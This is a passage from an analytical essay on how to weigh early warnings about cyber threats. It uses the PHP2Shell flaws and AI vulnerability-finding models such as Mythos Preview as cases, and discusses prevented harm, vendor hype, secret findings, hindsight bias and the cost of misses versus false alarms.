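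Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. We can't use the 25 servers to judge that, because nobody knew the number on October 21. Installing the fix at once was clearly sensible for anyone who ran PHP. Whether a bank should have shut down its website is harder to judge, because that depends on how the bank ran PHP and how soon it could install the fix.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

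People who acted on the warning may have prevented some of the feared harm. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. The largest web hosts had received fixes before the public release, which probably prevented many break-ins, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker also admits expecting a first wave of mass hacks.

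A forecast of mass break-ins would score badly here even if it correctly predicted what would have happened without the patches. When people make a large effort to prevent the predicted harm before the deadline, a reader should hesitate to call the warning false. But anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the harm was prevented, so the claim needs evidence.

The best evidence comes from unpatched systems. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Yet nine days after the release, no WordPress site was known to have been compromised, although WordPress runs on PHP. Patching therefore can't fully explain the lack of known compromises, and the difficulty of the exploit must have mattered too. This comparison is rough because unpatched servers tend to be less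 valuable and less closely watched than patched ones.

Analysts can reduce the problem by publishing two probabilities in advance, such as 60% if few companies install the fix and 5% if most do. Only one condition will come true, so the other forecast can't be scored, but readers can at least see how much the analyst expected the fix to help.

### Publicity and vendors' interests

News coverage tends to reflect how many people a flaw could affect, because that number is available on the first day. On November 4, the full headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers". Three weeks later, the known campaign had hit 25 servers. Repeated stories cause double counting, and coverage like this can also lead an analyst to overrate the harm.

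AI developers add to the problem because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* observes that such announcements have fuelled speculation about future attacks. It helps to check whether the company has left out failed attempts, the cost of each success or the amount of human help.

Security vendors see attacks that nobody else can, so it would be a mistake to discount everything they publish. In early 2026, for example, the security company Cisco Talos discovered a cybercrime group that used AI-written attack plans and scripts in break-ins. The company sells protection against such groups, but its finding describes actual attacks rather than possible ones. Other companies can check this kind of report if it includes technical traces to search for in their own records.

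Putting a number on the suspicion also helps. Critics called Wiblin's explainer video alarmist, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he responds that he is "50/50" on the question. This is more useful than a defence of the video, because viewers can use it to judge how far to discount what they saw.

### Findings kept secret

The public record leaves out many findings, sometimes for good reasons. The security firm Calif reported the PHP flaws on August 11, but a scan of public sources would have found nothing during the ten weeks developers worked on a fix. At least one attacker knew about the flaws before the public did. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17.

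When word of the flaw began to leak, outsiders had to rely on screenshots and rumours. Daubois judges that these reports were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed, including which setting would protect a server until the fix arrived. An analyst could have rated the severity and the practical advice separately, and waited for the developers to confirm the advice before passing it on.

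When a model is kept secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is a real danger or the evidence for that is weak. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who thought Mythos sounded overhyped because outsiders couldn't evaluate it. The critic accepted some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found flaws and how much people had helped.

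The best remedy is a test by someone independent with access, such as the AI Security Institute's examination of Mythos Preview. But the tester depends on the company for access and may not be free to publish everything. Where no such test exists, analysts should record in the register that the evidence is secret. Rating it "low" would imply that somebody had looked and found little.

### Choosing famous missed signals

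Writers on weak signals often begin with a famous failure. Van Veen and Ortt open with the COVID-19 pandemic and the 1970s oil crisis, then discuss Microsoft's dismissal of the iPhone. Such cases show how people overlook a signal, but not how often a similar signal deserves attention, because the writers chose them after learning what happened.

In the example of 200 findings, suppose that experts had dismissed nine of the ten that mattered and 152 of the 190 that didn't. Then only nine of the 161 dismissed findings (5.6%) would have mattered, hardly more than the 5% for all findings. A book about those nine would make dismissal look like an excellent clue, because it would leave out the other 152. People rarely write about warnings that came to nothing.

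Readers can recognise this error when the examples include no failures. To avoid it, a researcher has to start from a complete dated list, such as an old scan that includes its rejected findings, and trace what happened to every entry. Few organisations keep such lists, and even a complete one contains only what somebody noticed at the time.

### Dismissing a signal because nothing has happened

An analyst who reacts to these false alarms by ignoring new findings until there are victims can look very accurate while missing every finding that matters. In the example, an analyst who dismisses all 200 findings is right about 190 of them, or 95%. The scan correctly flags eight findings and correctly passes over 171, so it is right about 179, or just under 90%.

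Weighing errors by the harm they cause, instead of counting correct answers, removes this illusion. The scan catches eight important findings and raises 19 false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the scan is worthwhile if a missed finding does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (19 ÷ 8). In security, a miss can easily do a hundred times as much harm. The exact ratio is often a guess, but a manager who wants to ignore every early finding is implicitly claiming that the ratio is very low.

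A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence that there are none when victims rarely talk. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that thieves are already using the invoice method, but only a 20% chance that the analyst would have heard by now if they were. In 100 such cases, the analyst would have heard nothing in all 50 without thieves and in 40 of the 50 with them. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the probability of active thieves only to 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. If the analyst had a 90% chance of hearing about active thieves, hearing nothing would lower the probability that they exist to 9%. Before writing "no known attacks", analysts should ask who would have noticed an attack and whether that person would have told anyone.

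The PHP flaws illustrate this error as well as exaggerated fear. An outside audit found one of them in 2024. According to Greig, the PHP Foundation said its security team could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Few developers knew that part of the code well enough, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to break in. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. In 2026, researchers using AI tools found a way to break in, and the fix became the foundation's top priority.

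The team had reasonable grounds for setting the finding aside. Most flaws never attract an attack, and a bad fix could have damaged millions of working websites. But "no known way to exploit it" described only what people had managed so far, and the team could not control how long it would stay true. A safer reason to set a finding aside is a safeguard, such as a payment cap, that would stop an attacker who did find a way.

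Rowe and colleagues report that scanners who face too much information tend to analyse trivial findings too much or important ones too little. A team can't keep investigating everything, but when it sets a finding aside, it can record what evidence would justify reopening it. For the PHP flaw, the entry might have read, "Reopen if anyone shows that this can run an attacker's code." Somebody then has to search for that evidence from time to time, because an attacker who is first to find a way to exploit a flaw will keep it secret.

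If a team has set aside 40 flaws because exploiting them takes rare skill, one new AI model could make all 40 decisions out of date at once. The team should therefore label the flaws it set aside for this reason and review them together whenever a model like Mythos Preview appears. Most of them probably still won't matter, and the team may have time to recheck only those where a wrong decision would do the most harm.
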